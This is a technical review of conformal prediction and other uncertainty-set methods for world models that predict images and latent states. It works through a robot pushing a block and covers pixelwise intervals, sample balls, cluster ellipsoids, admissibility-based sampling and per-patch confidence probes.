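# Uncertainty sets for world models that predict images and latent states

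## World models, conformal prediction and what a set could cover

A world model is a learned simulator. It takes an agent's past observations and a proposed action and predicts what the agent will observe next, or a compressed code of it. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, trace the idea to an early control system by Schmidhuber, whose controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Ha and Schmidhuber later brought it into modern deep learning. In the survey's notation the model is a conditional distribution

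$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $o$ is an observation, $a$ an action, $r$ a reward and $s$ a latent state, meaning a vector that summarises whatever the model needs from the past. Agents use such models to try out actions before taking them.

Since the predictions contain errors, a user would like to know how large they are. An uncertainty set, or prediction set, is a set of outcomes that should contain the true one with a stated probability, say 90%. For a single number, such as tomorrow's temperature, the set is an interval, and statisticians understand well how to construct it. World models predict images and vectors inside neural networks, and for these outputs it is less obvious what the set should contain or what one can infer about the physical world from its coverage.

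Suppose a robot arm works over a table, with one camera above it and a T-shaped block lying a hand's width from the table's edge. Before the arm moves, the controller must use the current image to predict the result of a candidate action, a three-centimetre push towards the edge. A simulated version of this scene, Push-T, is a standard benchmark. In its experiments, *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses camera images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so each image contains 150,528 numbers. A person cares about far fewer facts: where the block ends up, how far it has turned and whether it has fallen off.

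### Three kinds of world model

The recurrent state space model, or RSSM, is the dynamics model inside Dreamer, a family of reinforcement-learning agents. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) introduced it in an agent named PlaNet. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the version in DreamerV3. Leaving aside its predictors for reward and for the end of an episode, it has four parts:

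- a memory, $h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$;
- a prior, $\hat z_t \sim p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$;
- an encoder, which gives the posterior, $z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$;
- a decoder, $\hat o_t \sim p_\phi(\hat o_t \mid h_t, z_t)$.

In the scene with the block, $h_t$ summarizes the earlier frames and the push command. From $h_t$ alone, the network computes the prior, a distribution over codes for the next image. After the arm moves, the encoder combines the new image $o_t$ with $h_t$ to compute the posterior, and the model samples the code $z_t$ from it. This code consists of discrete variables in DreamerV3 and Gaussian variables in the original RSSM. When the agent plans several steps ahead, it has no new images, so the model samples from the prior instead and feeds each sample back into its memory. This process is called a rollout, and Dreamer learns its behaviour entirely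 from such rollouts.

Training adjusts all the parts together. One loss makes the decoder reconstruct the image. Another moves the prior towards the posterior by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. A third, with a tenth of the weight, moves the posterior towards the prior, so that the codes become easier to predict. Hafner and colleagues clip both divergence losses at 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so these losses no longer affect training once the divergence falls below that. The prior is a probability distribution, but training does not guarantee that a region holding 90% of its mass will contain the later code 90% of the time. The posterior is also the output of a network, and it depends on the memory as well as the image.

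Feature-prediction models are trained without reconstructing images. Zhou and colleagues used DINOv2, an image network pretrained for general use on a large image collection, as the encoder and froze its weights. The encoder turns each image into a grid of vectors, one per image patch. A second network takes the last few grids and the actions and predicts the next grid. It is trained to reduce the squared distance between this prediction and the grid that the encoder computes from the real next image. They also trained a decoder separately so that people can look at the predictions, but the planner does not use it. The planner searches for actions whose predicted final latent state is close to the latent state of a goal image.

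Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train the encoder too:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}_\theta(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}_\phi(z_t, a_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 .$$

On its own, this loss has a useless solution in which the encoder maps every image to the same point, so the prediction is always perfect. A second term prevents this collapse by pushing the latent states towards a standard Gaussian distribution. The encoder compresses the whole image of the table to 192 numbers. Larger models of this kind include V-JEPA 2-AC, whose action-conditioned predictor was trained on under 62 hours of robot interaction, according to *DUET-DINO* (2026). *DUET-DINO* also notes that most latent world models depend on one external camera, as the robot in the example does.

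The predictors in these models in effect return one vector, with no spread around it. Once the image after the push exists, the encoder maps it to a single latent state, which is the target, and the prediction's distance from it is easy to measure.

Video diffusion models generate the future as footage. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image or a video remains. The latent kind does this in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that shrink video and restore it. The DreamX Team (2026), in *DreamX-Phi 1.0*, pose the task as modelling

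$$p_\theta(o_1, \dots, o_T \mid o_0, a_1, \dots, a_T, \ell),$$

the future frames given the first frame, a sequence of gripper poses and openings, and a language instruction $\ell$. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) describes the mechanics for a similar model. The latent of the current image stays clean, fifteen future latents start as Gaussian noise, and encodings of the actions, aligned frame by frame, steer the denoising. The planning method in that paper works on the fifteen latents directly and decodes them only for display, so even a video model may never produce an image in use.

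A video model generates a different video of the same push for each draw of noise, but the spread of these videos may have little to do with the spread of real outcomes. The DreamX Team lists the typical faults of a convincing rollout: the gripper misses the block or passes through it, the block does not respond to contact, or it changes shape after a grasp. The team attributes these faults to the arm and the object often filling only a small part of the frame, so that the static background dominates a loss averaged over all of it. The team therefore gives the object's region more weight in training.

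### Split conformal prediction

Suppose an engineer must certify that a push will leave the block on the table. If she checks the model's predicted outcome, or a thousand sampled ones, her conclusion applies to the real table only if the real outcome is among those she checked. With a set that contains the real outcome with probability 95%, she can check every member. At most 5% of all pushes will then pass the check and still end with the block on the floor, because this can happen only when the set does not contain the real outcome.

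The model's own uncertainty estimate is a poor substitute. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, trained five one-step predictors on the latent states of an RSSM and used their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from lack of data. On simulated control tasks, the disagreement captured local uncertainty. Over long rollouts, however, the imagined states could drift back into familiar regions of latent space, where the predictors agree, while the real system went elsewhere. The disagreement was then low even though the error was large.

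Conformal prediction obtains its probability from past errors and needs no trust in the model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits decades of work by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators for the theory. The split version, which fits large neural networks because it needs no retraining, works as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out:

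1. Train the model on one part of the data and change nothing in it afterwards.
2. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, a number that grows as the outcome $y$ agrees less with what the model predicts for the input $x$. The plainest choice is the absolute error $|y - \hat f(x)|$.
3. Compute the scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ on $n$ held-out cases, the calibration set.
4. Sort them and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate. If $k$ exceeds $n$, set $\hat q = \infty$.
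5. For a new input $x$, return $C(x) = \{\, y : s(x,y) \le \hat q \,\}$.

Suppose the outcome is the distance in millimetres that the block slides. The engineer makes nine calibration pushes and compares each with the model's prediction. The sorted errors are 1.1, 1.4, 2.0, 2.3, 2.9, 3.4, 4.2, 5.0 and 9.7. For 80% coverage, $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, so $\hat q = 5.0$. If the model now predicts a slide of 30 mm, the set is the interval from 25 to 35 mm. For 95% coverage, $k = 10$, but there are only nine scores, so the set is the whole line. A finite threshold needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration cases, which means 19 for 95% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. Making 999 physical pushes would be a lot of work for a robot.

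Coverage rests on exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed collection. Suppose the nine calibration pushes and the new push are exchangeable. Their ten scores are then exchangeable as well, because steps 1 and 2 fixed the score function beforehand without any of the ten. The new score is equally likely to take each rank from 1 to 10, ties aside. It therefore falls among the eight smallest with probability 8/10, and this happens exactly when it does not exceed the eighth smallest of the nine calibration scores. In general,

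$$\mathbb{P}\big(S_{n+1} \le \hat q\big) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha .$$

This argument does not depend on the model's accuracy or on the form of the data's distribution. The interval for a bad model still has 80% coverage, but it is wide.

The engineer can easily break the exchangeability assumption. If she calibrates with gentle pushes and the robot then pushes hard, the new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. The same happens when a planner picks the push because its predicted result looks good. Fifteen frames from one push also don't count as fifteen calibration cases, because errors tend to grow along a rollout and so the order of the frames matters. She can plausibly treat the whole push as one case that is exchangeable with other pushes.

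How useful the set is depends on the choice of score, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the single most important decision in applying the method. With the absolute error, every push gets an interval of the same width. But a push through the middle of the block is easier to predict than one that catches a corner and spins it. A scaled score, $|y - \hat f(x)| / \hat\sigma(x)$, where $\hat\sigma(x)$ estimates the typical error at $x$, gives wider intervals to the pushes that are harder to predict. If the outcome is a vector, the length of the error vector is a valid score, and the set is a ball around the prediction. It is harder to say whether length is a sensible measure of error in a learned latent space.

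### What marginal coverage leaves out

The probability in the guarantee is an average over the new case and also over the calibration data. This is marginal coverage,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so coverage with any one small set can be well off the target. For independent pushes with no tied scores, coverage at the 80% setting varies around 0.8 across calibration sets of nine pushes, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. With 999 pushes, the standard deviation is about 0.013.

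However much calibration data there is, the guarantee holds only on average over cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predicted ranges for blood pressure hold for 95% of patients overall. They might hold for no patient under 25, as long as they hold for enough older patients to keep the average at 95%. Likewise, if one in twenty of the robot's pushes happens close to the table's edge, a 95% set can contain the truth for every push in the middle and miss it for every push at the edge, where the engineer needs it.

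The failure rate can be higher among the pushes she approves. At most 5% of all pushes both pass her check and end badly, but if only one push in ten passes, up to half of the approved pushes could end badly.

What she would like is conditional coverage, the same probability at each individual input:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x .$$

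No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution. Barber and colleagues restate a result of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman: if a method has conditional coverage for every distribution, then its sets have infinite expected length at almost every input that has no probability mass of its own. This is because, with a continuous input, the calibration data never contain the exact $x$ in question, and without further assumptions the outcomes at $x$ might be unlike those at its neighbours. One useless procedure does achieve 95% coverage at every input, by returning the whole line with probability 95% and the empty set otherwise.

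A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, so the proposition does not strictly apply to camera inputs. In practice, no image of the table comes up twice, so the same difficulty arises.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of cases. A crude way to get this is to demand 99.5% marginal coverage, because even if all the misses fell into one such subgroup, they would be at most 5% of it. Their main theorem shows that no distribution-free method gives sets with essentially shorter expected length than this kind of construction. A user can do better by accepting a narrower guarantee or adding an assumption. She can name a limited family of groups in advance, such as pushes near the edge and pushes in the middle, and calibrate for them, or she can assume that outcomes change smoothly with the input,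 which makes conditional coverage achievable as the data grow without limit. Both options are awkward with images, which have no ready-made groups or notion of a nearby input.

### What the set could cover

In the sliding-distance example, the outcome $y$ was already a measured number. With a world model, the engineer has to choose what $y$ is, and the theorem holds for any choice.

She could have the set cover the pixels of the next frame, perhaps with an interval for each pixel. The camera records the true frame, so she needs nothing else to score the prediction. It then matters whether the claim is about all pixels at once or a proportion of them. If the block fills 40 by 40 pixels, it takes up about 3% of a 224 by 224 frame, so intervals that contain the true values of 95% of the pixels in every frame could still be wrong at every pixel of the block.

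With a video generator, she could require that at least one of, say, twenty generated videos is acceptable, instead of asking for the exact frame. She would have to define "acceptable", perhaps as the block coming to rest within five millimetres of where the real one did, and a person or a program would have to apply that definition to every calibration case. The claim covers the twenty videos as a set, so she would not know which of them are acceptable, and a check has to go through them all.

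The next latent state is the natural target for a feature-prediction model. Its true value is $\mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1})$, which is not observed directly but computed by the encoder from the real next image. In an RSSM the corresponding target is the posterior, and whoever builds the set has to specify whether it should cover a sample from the posterior, its mean or the whole distribution, and which memory state the posterior is conditioned on. In both cases the encoder defines the truth, so an encoder that maps every image to the same point would give perfect coverage with a set of size zero.

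A planner that looks several steps ahead needs the whole latent trajectory to lie inside its sets at once, which is a stronger requirement than coverage at each step. With 95% coverage for each of fifteen predicted latents, the probability that all fifteen lie inside their sets would be about 46% if the misses were independent. Without assumptions about how the misses are related, that probability is only guaranteed to be at least 25%.

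The last candidate is a physical fact, such as the block's final position or whether it is still on the table. This is what the engineer wanted from the start, and the set is easy to read because it is either an interval in millimetres or a subset of {on the table, on the floor}. The true value now has to come from outside the model, from a ruler, a motion-capture system, a simulator's internal state or a person who looks.

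A set that covers the latent state does not necessarily cover the block's position, because the encoder may map tables with the block in different places to the same latent state. In Push-T, Maes and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict physical quantities from the 192 numbers of the latent state. The probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.999 with the block's position and 0.990 with its angle; linear probes reached 0.986 and 0.902. These results are encouraging about the encoder, but they are averages over test images, and a high correlation does not limit the error for one push near the edge. If the engineer wants a probability for the position, she has to calibrate the probe's position predictions against measured outcomes.

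## Prediction sets for generated images and video

Methods for building a prediction set for the next camera frame differ in whether the set should contain most of the pixels, the whole image, or at least one acceptable sample among several.

### An interval for every pixel

A network that predicts an image can also estimate its error at each pixel. *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) turns such estimates into intervals with a guarantee. The paper applies the method to scientific imaging, where a network that sharpens a quick, incomplete scan may add structure that the specimen lacks. The method needs only a network that takes an image and returns one, so it also fits a world model that predicts the next frame.

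For an input $x$, the network returns the prediction $\hat f(x)$ and two other images, $\tilde l(x)$ and $\tilde u(x)$, which estimate how far the true value might lie below and above the prediction at each pixel. These estimates may be poor, so a calibration step multiplies all of them by a single number $\lambda$. The interval at each pixel then runs from $\hat f - \lambda \tilde l$ to $\hat f + \lambda \tilde u$, and $\mathcal T_\lambda(x)$ denotes all the intervals for the image.

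The loss $L$ for an image is the fraction of its pixels whose true value falls outside the interval. The user picks an average loss $\alpha$ that she can tolerate and a probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. With $n$ calibration images, the procedure is:

1. Start with a $\lambda$ so large that the intervals contain every true pixel value.
2. Lower $\lambda$ by a small step and average the loss over the calibration images.
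3. Add the margin $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to this average.
4. Repeat until the sum exceeds $\alpha$, then go back one step and keep that $\lambda$.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent quantities between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. The result is what Angelopoulos and colleagues call a risk-controlling prediction set:

$$\mathbb P\Big(\mathbb E\big[L(\mathcal T_{\hat\lambda}(X), Y)\big] > \alpha\Big) \le \delta .$$

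The expectation is over new images, and the probability is over the draw of calibration images. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, there is at least a 90% chance that the calibration data produce intervals that miss at most 10% of pixels on average over new images.

The pixels in an image are not independent, so $n$ is the number of images. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 3,474 calibration images in their experiment on knee scans, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.018. The intervals may then miss up to 8.2% of the calibration pixels. With 100 images the margin is 0.107, which is above $\alpha$, so step 4 would fail at the start. Their experiment on white blood cells had only 100 calibration images and relied on the tighter bounds that they use in practice.

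Quantile regression worked best of the several methods compared for training the length estimates. With this method, the network learns two values for each pixel, one that the truth falls below 5% of the time and one that it falls below 95% of the time. After calibration, every method kept the average loss under the 10% limit, and quantile regression had the shortest intervals. In one knee scan, the network drew a structure that does not appear in the complete scan, and the intervals there were long.

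According to the abstract, the intervals contain the true value of each pixel with a chosen probability. The formal guarantee is weaker because it covers only the fraction of pixels whose true values fall within their intervals, averaged over all images. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the intervals may miss an average of 6,553 pixels per 256 by 256 frame. They could therefore miss an entire 20 by 20 block, which is 400 pixels or 0.61% of the frame, in every image and still meet the guarantee.

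Suppose the push moves the block 20 pixels to the side, while the network always predicts that nothing moves. If we ignore the arm, the prediction is wrong at the 800 pixels that make up the block's old and new positions, which is 1.2% of the frame. The calibration procedure sets $\lambda$ to cover 90% of all pixels, so the camera noise on the bare table determines $\lambda$. The resulting intervals are a few grey levels wide, and at the block's new position they don't contain the block's pixel values.

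Pixelwise quantile intervals can miss the block even if the network's predictions are perfect. Suppose the block is equally likely to come to rest in any of 40 places that don't overlap, and the network predicts these probabilities exactly. Each pixel in those places then shows the block 2.5% of the time, so its 5% and 95% quantiles are both the colour of the table. The intervals therefore exclude the block everywhere, and in every real frame all 400 of the block's pixels fall outside them.

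The engineer could choose a much smaller $\alpha$, but it must be below 0.61% to rule out intervals that miss the whole block in every frame. Hoeffding's margin alone then requires about 31,000 independent calibration frames. Even at $\alpha = 0.3\%$, the intervals could miss the whole block in almost half of all frames. Tighter bounds need fewer calibration frames, but they still limit only the average miss rate across pixels and frames.

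Angelopoulos and colleagues recognised that intervals could meet the requirement and still fail on all the most difficult pixels. They therefore sort pixels into four groups by interval length and compare the fraction missed in each group. They do this after calibration, and the guarantee does not cover it. The check is also too coarse to detect misses in the block, whose 400 pixels make up 2.4% of one group.

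Changing the loss deals with the problem more directly. The procedure works for any loss between 0 and 1 that cannot grow when the intervals widen, so the engineer can count only the pixels the block covers in the real frame. This requires a person or program to outline the block in every calibration frame. Because one factor $\lambda$ scales all the intervals, those over the bare table widen too. The intervals at all 40 places would have to stretch from the colour of the table to the colour of the block, and such a set contains a frame with 40 blocks and a frame with none, because separate intervals cannot enforce that there is exactly one block.

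### Balls around generated samples

A generator that samples whole frames can keep that fact, since each good sample shows one block. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples*, build the set from the samples themselves. For each calibration case, with input $X_i$ and real outcome $Y_i$, they draw $K$ samples $\hat Y_{i1}, \dots, \hat Y_{iK}$ from the generator and take the distance from the real outcome to the nearest one as the nonconformity score:

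$$E_i = \min_{1 \le k \le K} \lVert Y_i - \hat Y_{ik} \rVert .$$

The radius $\hat r$ is the conformal quantile of these scores. For a new input, the method draws $K$ fresh samples, and the prediction set is the union of the balls of radius $\hat r$ around them.

Suppose a push usually moves the block about 30 mm, but about 60 mm when the finger catches a corner. With samples of 29, 30, 31, 58 and 61 mm and a radius of 3 mm around each, the prediction set covers 26 to 34 mm and 55 to 64 mm. A single interval covering both ranges would also include the distances between them, where the block never stops.

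The coverage proof uses the standard rank argument of split conformal prediction, which applies because each case gets its own independent samples and the scores therefore stay exchangeable. Coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, if no two scores are equal, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. The method never evaluates a probability density, so it suits video diffusion models, which can produce samples but usually do not give the probability of a particular video.

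Wang and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets where the task is to predict a single number, using 40 samples per input and a coverage target of 90%. Measured coverage was 89% or 90% on every dataset. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, the sets had an average length of 128, compared with 204 for the best method that returns one interval and 116 for a method that cuts off an estimated density at a threshold. Wang and colleagues' own variant, which first discards the samples with the lowest estimated density, reduced the average length to 103. When predicting the two coordinates of New York taxi destinations, the balls covered 90% of 200 test trips with less than half the area of the best method that returns one connected region.

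On two datasets of Facebook comments, the balls had an estimated coverage of 82% on the worst-covered slice of inputs, while several methods with adaptive intervals reached 86% to 89%. The balls' lower coverage may be partly because they have the same radius for every input.

The largest outcome in these tests has eight numbers, and for that one Wang and colleagues looked at two numbers at a time, because the volume of a high-dimensional set is hard to estimate. A colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608. The effect of dimension on the radius can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose the generator is perfect, and each of the $d$ numbers in a frame varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. The real frame and a sample are then two independent draws. Their squared difference averages $2\sigma^2$ in each number, so the distance between them is close to

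$$\sigma\sqrt{2d}.$$

For large $d$, this distance hardly varies from one sample to the next. With $d = 196{,}608$, the nearest of 20 samples is only about a quarter of one percent closer than a typical sample, and the nearest of 1,000 is less than half a percent closer. In low dimensions, though, extra samples shrink the balls, because the radius falls roughly as $K^{-1/d}$. Halving the radius takes four times as many samples for a taxi destination, which has two coordinates, and 256 times as many for an outcome with eight numbers.

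For a fairly noisy camera, with $\sigma$ equal to 5 grey levels out of 255, the radius is about $5 \times 627 = 3{,}135$. The block covers 400 pixels in three colours, or 1,200 numbers. If it differs from the table by 80 levels in each, erasing it produces a frame $80\sqrt{1200} \approx 2{,}770$ away from the original. This is less than the radius, so the ball around each sample also contains a copy of that sample with the block missing from the table.

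A real camera would almost never record this copy, since its noise would have to match the noise in the sample. But the engineer checks every member of the set and will always find one that shows an empty table. She therefore can't approve any push, even though the generator is perfect and the set has 90% coverage.

Independent noise in every pixel is an extreme case. The important quantity is the number of directions in which outcomes vary appreciably. In a clean simulator, outcomes may vary in little more than the position and angle of the block. One reason to work in a compressed space is to remove noise before measuring distance.

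### Clusters in place of balls

In the example with independent noise, a ball around the average frame would need a radius of only about $\sigma\sqrt d$. Centring the balls on single samples makes them about 1.4 times wider, because each sample carries noise of its own. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*, therefore centre their sets on averages. Their method, CP4Gen, draws 30 samples and sorts them into $K$ clusters with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres and moves each centre to the average of its points until nothing changes. For cluster $k$ it computes the mean $\mu_k$, the covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ and the weight $w_k$, which is the cluster's share of the samples. The score is

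$$s(x,y) = -\log \max_{1\le k\le K} \, w_k\, \mathcal N\big(y;\, \mu_k,\, \Sigma_k + \beta^2 I\big),$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the Gaussian density and $\beta^2$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. Setting the score below the conformal quantile $\hat q$ gives one ellipsoid per cluster:

$$(y-\mu_k)^\top(\Sigma_k+\beta^2 I)^{-1}(y-\mu_k) \;\le\; 2\hat q + 2\log w_k - \log\det(\Sigma_k+\beta^2 I) - d\log 2\pi .$$

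Because the weight appears on the right side, a cluster with fewer samples gets a smaller ellipsoid than another cluster of the same shape. If the right side is negative, the cluster adds nothing to the set. The method of Wang and colleagues corresponds to the special case in which every sample is its own cluster, and it gives a stray sample a ball as large as any other. Yang and colleagues use data separate from the calibration cases to choose the $K$ that minimises the volume of the set, so the coverage proof still holds.

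The comparison used the same generators, a target of 90% and 30 samples for both methods. In the table, size means length for one number, area for two and volume for four.

| Outcome | Numbers predicted | Coverage, balls | Coverage, clusters | Size, balls | Size, clusters | Clusters used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data with 25 peaks | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.48 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Bicycle rentals | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 147.22 | 120.93 | 1 |
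| Taxi destination | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 30 |
| Heating and cooling load | 2 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 23.30 | 21.83 | 1 |
| Rainfall, two hemispheres | 2 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.0082 | 0.0072 | 1 |
| Rainfall, four quadrants | 4 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 1 |

A single cluster worked best on most of the real datasets, which suggests that the generator's distribution had one main peak on those datasets and that the many balls had mostly been fitting noise. The taxi data needed all 30 clusters, which makes the two methods identical. Both methods fell short of the target coverage for the two hemispheres. The calibration data for rainfall come from simulated years up to 2014 and the test data from 2015 to 2100, so the cases are not exchangeable, which probably explains the shortfall.

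Yang and colleagues also conclude that clusters help more when the predicted numbers are correlated, but their evidence is weak. In a case study, the prediction set shrank by 14% for rainfall in two neighbouring cities and by 6% for the two hemispheres. On average, however, it shrank more for the hemispheres (about 12%) than for the cities (about 7%).

The rainfall data begin as maps of 96 by 192 values, but Yang and colleagues reduced each map to between two and four numbers before building any set, so that they could measure volumes. The experiments therefore don't show how the method would work on an outcome the size of an image. Thirty samples can vary in at most 29 directions, and a full map has 18,432. In the remaining directions the covariance matrix contains only $\beta^2$, a constant the user picked, which would dominate the score. Yang and colleagues recommend simpler covariance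 matrices for such cases and expect to keep most of the gain, but they did not test this.

The engineer can use the same reduction by running a tracking program on each generated video, recording where the block comes to rest, and building ellipsoids over two coordinates and an angle, for which 30 samples are plenty. If she applies the same tracker to the real footage, the set covers the tracker's estimate of where the real block came to rest, including any tracking errors.

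### Sampling until one is acceptable

For a long program or an essay, distance to a correct answer means little, but a test can often show whether an output is good. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses such a test, an admissibility function $A(x,y)$ that equals 1 if output $y$ is acceptable for input $x$ and 0 otherwise. The prediction set is a list of samples, and conformal prediction determines how long the list must be.

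For each calibration input $X_i$, the method samples up to $M$ outputs one at a time and records the position $K_i$ of the first acceptable one, or $K_i = M+1$ if none is acceptable. The task is then to predict an upper bound on this number, which ordinary conformal methods can do.

The bound starts from an estimate. If a sample is acceptable with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ independent samples all fail is $(1-p)^k$. A separate network, trained on other inputs, predicts this success probability as $\hat f(x)$, and the estimated number of samples is

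$$\hat q_\alpha(x) = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-\hat f(x))} \right\rceil .$$

For $\hat f(x) = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ this gives 7. The network may be wrong, so the method computes the shortfall $\max\{0, K_i - \hat q_\alpha(X_i)\}$ on each calibration input and adds the conformal quantile of these shortfalls to every later estimate. If the quantile is 2, the method draws 9 samples for this input. If the total exceeds $M$, it abstains, which formally means that it returns the set of all possible outputs. The guarantee is

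$$\mathbb P\big(\exists\, Y \in \hat C(X_{n+1}) : A(X_{n+1}, Y) = 1\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

An abstention counts as a success here because it returns the set of all outputs, which contains an acceptable one. The guarantee is therefore less useful the more often the method abstains. Shahrokhi and colleagues tested the method with language models on programming, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with a budget of 25 samples. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini found a correct answer within 25 samples about 85% of the time, so no method with that budget can guarantee 90% success without abstaining. At $\alpha$ near 0.1, the better version of the method gave a finite list with an acceptable answer for at least 45% of inputs on three of the benchmarks, so abstentions could account for as much as half of the guaranteed 90%. An earlier method, conformal language modelling,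 abstained on every mathematics problem until $\alpha$ reached 0.2.

An acceptable sample helps the engineer predict the future only if the test for acceptability depends on what actually happens. A program that passes its tests, for example, is correct regardless of what happens next. If she accepts any video with physically plausible motion, the acceptable video in the set may show the block sliding smoothly to the left while the real block slides to the right. The set's guarantee still holds, because it covers only the plausibility of the motion.

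If the engineer accepts a video only when its block stops within 5 mm of where the real one stopped, the test requires the recorded outcome as well as the input. Calibration cases include both, and the rank argument still applies. The list contains an acceptable video exactly when the real resting place is within 5 mm of the resting place in one of the videos, so the prediction set is again a union of balls. The engineer fixes the radius and calibrates the number of samples, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues do. Her threshold for an unsafe push must then allow for a 5 mm error in every video in the list.

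Covering a real future can take far more samples than the formula suggests. Suppose a certain kind of push leaves the block on the table 90% of the time and knocks it off 10% of the time, but the generator shows a fall in only 1% of its videos. A video is acceptable if it shows the correct result. Two videos are then enough for 90% coverage, and almost always both show the block on the table. For 95% coverage, the set must include a fall in half of the cases where the block will fall, which takes 69 videos. The average success rate of a single video is 89%, so the formula gives only two videos at the 95% level. The conformal correction has to add the other 67, and the method abstains if the budget is smaller than 69.

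At 90%, this guarantee is valid but gives no warning of the falls. At 95%, it gives a warning only half the time and makes the engineer's check fail on many good pushes, because half of all sets of 69 videos contain a fall whether or not a fall will actually happen.

### Confidence for each patch of a robot video

*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents C3, a method from Princeton University for models that generate robot footage from a sequence of actions. The methods described so far each return a set, whereas C3 returns a video with a map that shows how far to trust each part of it.

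Their video model is a diffusion transformer that works in the compressed space of an autoencoder. For each new video they take the activations of its second-to-last layer and feed them, with the action and the current noise level, into a smaller transformer, the probe. The probe outputs one number between 0 and 1 for every element of the compressed video. This number $\hat q$ is the estimated probability that the element is accurate, meaning that

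$$|\hat x - x^\star| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat x$ is the generated value of the element, $x^\star$ the value that the encoder computes from the real video, and $\varepsilon$ an accuracy threshold.

Mei and colleagues built three versions of the probe. The first uses a single fixed threshold, and the second sorts the error into bins and predicts a probability for each. The third and most flexible takes $\varepsilon$ as an extra input, so the user can choose the threshold when running the model. To avoid generating a complete video for every training label, they compare predicted and true values at one denoising step and rescale the threshold to match. Training the probe does not change the video model, because no gradients flow back into it.

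The training loss is a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for an accurate element and 0 for an inaccurate one. If the element is accurate with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 ,$$

with derivative $2(q-p)$ in $q$, so the unique minimum is at $q = p$. A probe that always reports 0.99 pays for it whenever it is wrong. Cross-entropy has the same property, and the two losses gave almost the same calibration.

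Mei and colleagues measure calibration by sorting elements into 20 bins of predicted confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with the fraction of its elements that were accurate. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of elements in each bin, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap. They trained and tested on two collections of real robot footage. Bridge shows a WidowX arm in 24 environments, and DROID shows a Panda arm doing a wider range of tasks, filmed by several cameras.

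On Bridge, with 110 test trajectories, the reported errors were low for all three versions. On DROID, with 83 trajectories, the average gap was 0.073 and the largest 0.174. Another test used 50 new trajectories recorded on a real WidowX arm in a toy kitchen, ten for each of five changes: unfamiliar background objects, coloured lighting, clutter, new target objects, and a gripper with a towel or a toy attached. The average gap there was 0.100 and the largest 0.171. Fifty trajectories in one kitchen is a small sample, but in this test the confidence estimates did not become unreliable when the scene changed.

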